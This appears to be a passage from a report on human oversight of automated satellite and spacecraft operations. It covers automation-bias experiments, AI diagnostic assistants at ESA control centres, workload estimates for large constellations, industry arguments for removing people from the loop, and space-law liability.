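This affects the earlier rule on when to wait for approval, which compares the spacecraft's error rate with the ground's. Suppose the spacecraft's software is wrong 5 percent of the time. If operators accept 7 percent of its errors and never reject a correct diagnosis, the ground's error rate is 0.05 × 0.07, or about 0.4 percent. If they accept 43 percent, it is about 2.1 percent. With equal losses, the spacecraft should act at once when the risk of waiting is above 4.6 percent in the first case and 2.9 percent in the second. Approval still helps in the second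 case, but much less than it would if the operators judged independently.

The same experiment is also good evidence for using the aids. When the aids worked correctly, students who had one diagnosed almost every fault, compared with about 91 percent for the unaided group, and reported a lower workload. If people follow 43 percent of an aid's errors and make no other mistakes, they do better with the aid as long as it is wrong less than about 21 percent of the time (0.09 / 0.43). That figure is rough, because people who often caught an aid being wrong would probably stop trusting it.

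Manzey and colleagues also tested for loss of skill by removing the aids at the end. The students diagnosed faults about as accurately as before. However, those who had used the most automated aid became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range by hand, while the other aided students improved. These students had used the aids for only two hours, so the result is weak evidence of what might happen to controllers over several years.

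### How far the evidence reaches

Flight controllers have more experience than students with a day's training, which could make them better or worse at supervising. ESA's *Human dependability* (2010) warns that controllers with too much experience of a system may become overconfident and let their attention drift, which is one reason for strict procedures and checklists.

Most research on how well people supervise automation comes from fields other than satellite operations. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire that measures people's tendency toward complacency, reports that both experts and novices monitor automation too little, especially when it is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human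 Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, likewise connect over-reliance with a long period of good performance before the first failure. A spacecraft's fault protection may go years between real emergencies, so its operators could easily come to trust it too much.

Missed alarms are a related problem. Hospital staff who hear many false alarms react more slowly to real ones, a pattern called alarm fatigue. Satellite operators are probably susceptible too, since large sets of monitors can produce many false alarms. But *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) finds little research on human factors in satellite operations compared with aviation, and the clearest examples of missed warnings in spaceflight come from accidents.

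Satellite control also differs from aviation in ways that probably make supervision harder. *Resilience in space* (Peldszus, 2014), a study of satellite control rooms, lists signal delay and the difficulty of verifying that a command has worked. A pilot can feel an aircraft shake, but only some satellite operators have ever seen their spacecraft, so they depend heavily on what the software displays.

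### Whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers have tested this with Daphne, a virtual assistant that helps people diagnose simulated spacecraft anomalies. They designed it for astronauts on long missions, who can't wait for answers from Earth, but the task resembles a ground controller's.

Daphne reduced workload in early laboratory tests. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022) reports an average workload score of 46 with the assistant and 66 without it. More than 70 percent of participants considered it reliable and trustworthy. These studies are small. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports on tests with 12 people and notes that little other research exists on resolving anomalies under time pressure.

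*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 30 people were divided into three groups whose assistant had high, medium or low accuracy. Each person worked once with explanations and once without. With explanations, people performed better, trusted the assistant more and felt more confident.

Worryingly, the assistant's accuracy had no significant effect on trust. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But if the result holds, explanations make people more willing to follow an assistant without helping them tell an accurate one from an inaccurate one.

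The type of explanation matters too. In a second experiment, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, compared a verbal estimate of how likely each diagnosis was with a numerical one with detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed version helped most in those cases. That is encouraging for human approval, because those are also the cases where an operator adds most. The harder case is a wrong diagnosis presented with confidence, like the one that misled Manzey's students.

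### AI assistants at European control centres

ESA's European Space Operations Centre (ESOC) and the German Space Operations Centre (GSOC) are introducing similar assistants. *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools from a project called AISHGO.

The first tool, AIIA, helps engineers investigate incidents at ground stations. It assigns each new incident a probable cause category, finds similar past incidents, and includes a language model called Engi that answers questions. Engi searches incident logs, reports, emails and chats for relevant passages and writes an answer from them. A second model then checks whether the passages support the answer.

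The engineers insisted on always seeing the list of similar incidents so that they could verify their own conclusions. This is sensible, though the software's classification may still influence them before they look at the list. In a cautious control room, engineers could give their own diagnosis before seeing the software's.

The second tool, SMAI, monitors spacecraft telemetry. Operators describe a pattern they want to find, which the project calls a signature. For example, a signature might match whenever an onboard unit changes its configuration without a command. SMAI searches new data for matches, emails the operators when it finds one, and suggests other readings that may be related. The team was also adding a function to detect breaks in long-term trends.

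The assistants classify, search, notify and suggest, but they don't send commands to spacecraft, so a mistake does harm only if a person acts on it or overlooks something because of it. In May 2025, the team was still working to reduce Engi's invented answers, and the paper gives no figure for how often Engi's answers are correct.

The evidence is better for a function that predicts faults in ground station clocks. In tests on past data, it detected several real problems an average of a week ahead, including one the clock engineers had missed. A tool like this can give a small team more time to think, which the authority to approve actions does not.

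### Thousands of satellites and one team

About 16,000 active satellites orbit the Earth, according to Halliwell's August 2026 essay, *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations*. Ilanko (2026), in *US authorises a million satellites for data centres*, reports that the US government will let SpaceX launch up to a million satellites by 2040, which would increase the number in orbit fifty-fold.

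Current ratios of satellites to operators are hard to find in public sources. At one extreme, *A Case for User-Centered Design in Satellite Command and Control* describes organisations that assign several people to each satellite or each contact. Nobody could run a constellation of 10,000 satellites that way. If one person could watch 20 satellites at once, the constellation would need 500 people on duty at any moment and about 2,100 on the payroll.

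Operators of large constellations therefore have to manage by exception, looking only at satellites that raise an alarm. Suppose each of the 10,000 satellites raises one alarm a month, and each alarm takes a person ten minutes to handle. The resulting 333 or so alarms a day would fill about seven eight-hour shifts. At the same rate, a million satellites would fill almost 700 shifts a day.

In the worst case, the workload could be much higher than these averages. If a faulty software update caused 5 percent of the 10,000 satellites to raise an alarm within the same hour, the team would face 83 hours of work at once. Each satellite therefore still needs a safe mode that works without human help while the team searches for the common cause.

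People also review a smaller share of actions after the event. If they reviewed a random one in 100 of Starlink's roughly 1,140 daily avoidance manoeuvres, and the software handled one in 1,000 badly, they would find the first bad case after about 88 days on average, by which time there would have been about 100 bad cases. Automatic checks that compare each manoeuvre with its plan would find such errors much sooner, and people could concentrate on the mismatches.

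### The argument for removing people from routine decisions

Martin Halliwell, a former chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES, argues that supervising an AI-managed fleet is becoming the only workable way to run large constellations. He cites gaps in radio contact and the number of collision warnings, which can reach dozens a day even for a mid-size constellation.

Halliwell is a partner at NewSpace Capital, a private equity firm that invests in growing space technology companies, some of which could profit from such a change. In a column in January, Halliwell (2026) warned that companies clinging to the old model may never catch up. The August essay first appeared under a headline with the words "AI is ready to run spacecraft", which Space.com's author page *Martin Halliwell* still shows. On 7 August, Space.com replaced the text with a heavily revised version in which operators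 still set the rules, review anomalies and step in when something looks wrong.

"We want to take the human out of the loop," Chiara Manfletti said at the 39th Space Symposium in 2024, according to The Space Report's *Artificial intelligence shows vast potential for tackling old space problems*. Manfletti, who runs Neuraspace, which sells space traffic management, argued that AI handles huge sets of tracking data better than people do.

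Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument. It mostly holds for collision avoidance, as the Starlink numbers showed, but is much weaker for rare faults. Engineers can learn from a constellation's thousands of collision warnings, but they may have no earlier example of a particular failure.

The case against full autonomy is that AI may not handle those rare events well. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, says that AI models struggle when something unprecedented happens, and that people should therefore keep making the final decisions. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, also thinks AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep human travellers safe. These judgements about AI in general may soon be outdated, but the narrower worry that a small network on a satellite may fail in situations its training did not cover applies to the systems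 that have flown so far.

Someone still has to decide when a decision is no longer routine. Lewis's software classified the spacecraft's excessive thruster firings as a fault it already had a rule for. The ground crew made a similar mistake when they treated an unexplained loss of control as resolved. Handing unusual cases to people works only if the spacecraft can identify them as unusual and the people have stayed in practice enough to deal with them.

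Jeffrey Parker of Advanced Space, which develops autonomous spacecraft, takes a position between the two sides. He told the satellite technology firm Kratos that a spacecraft should respond with AI only if engineers have fully tested the response and understand what it might do. His company would supervise its missions until they seemed trustworthy, but he thinks exploring the solar system will eventually require spacecraft to operate independently of Earth. Reducing supervision gradually depends on a record of correct decisions, which may also make supervisors complacent.

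### Who answers for the spacecraft

International law also requires supervision, but it places the duty on governments. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, and a private company's activities need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The treaty does not explicitly require a person to approve each manoeuvre or watch each satellite.

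A government can meet this duty partly through licences and reports. For instance, SpaceX reports its avoidance manoeuvres every six months, which lets the US regulator review automatic decisions months after the satellites made them. The November 2026 authorisation for up to a million satellites also sets deadlines, including seven years for the first launch. National licences can go further than the treaty, so a regulator could require human approval for particular actions.

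Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the state that launched a satellite is liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if no one was at fault. It makes no difference whether a person or a program gave the command. If the satellite damages another one in space, the launching state is liable only if the damage was its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible.

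The law firm Taylor Wessing argues that autonomous AI creates a gap in this second rule. The convention does not define fault, and lawyers have usually understood it as human negligence or a breach of a duty of care. If nobody can explain why a neural network made a manoeuvre, a victim may be unable to prove negligence. The operator could also claim that it took all due care and could not have foreseen the behaviour.

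The gap is real but probably narrower than this suggests, because people still decide whether to launch the software, how to test it and whether to monitor it. Conventional software raises the same questions. If Lewis had drifted into another satellite that night, a claimant could have pointed to the missing night shift and the untested safe mode without having to explain any thruster command. The treaties require an accountable state, and in practice an accountable operator, but they don't specify whether a human must make the decision.
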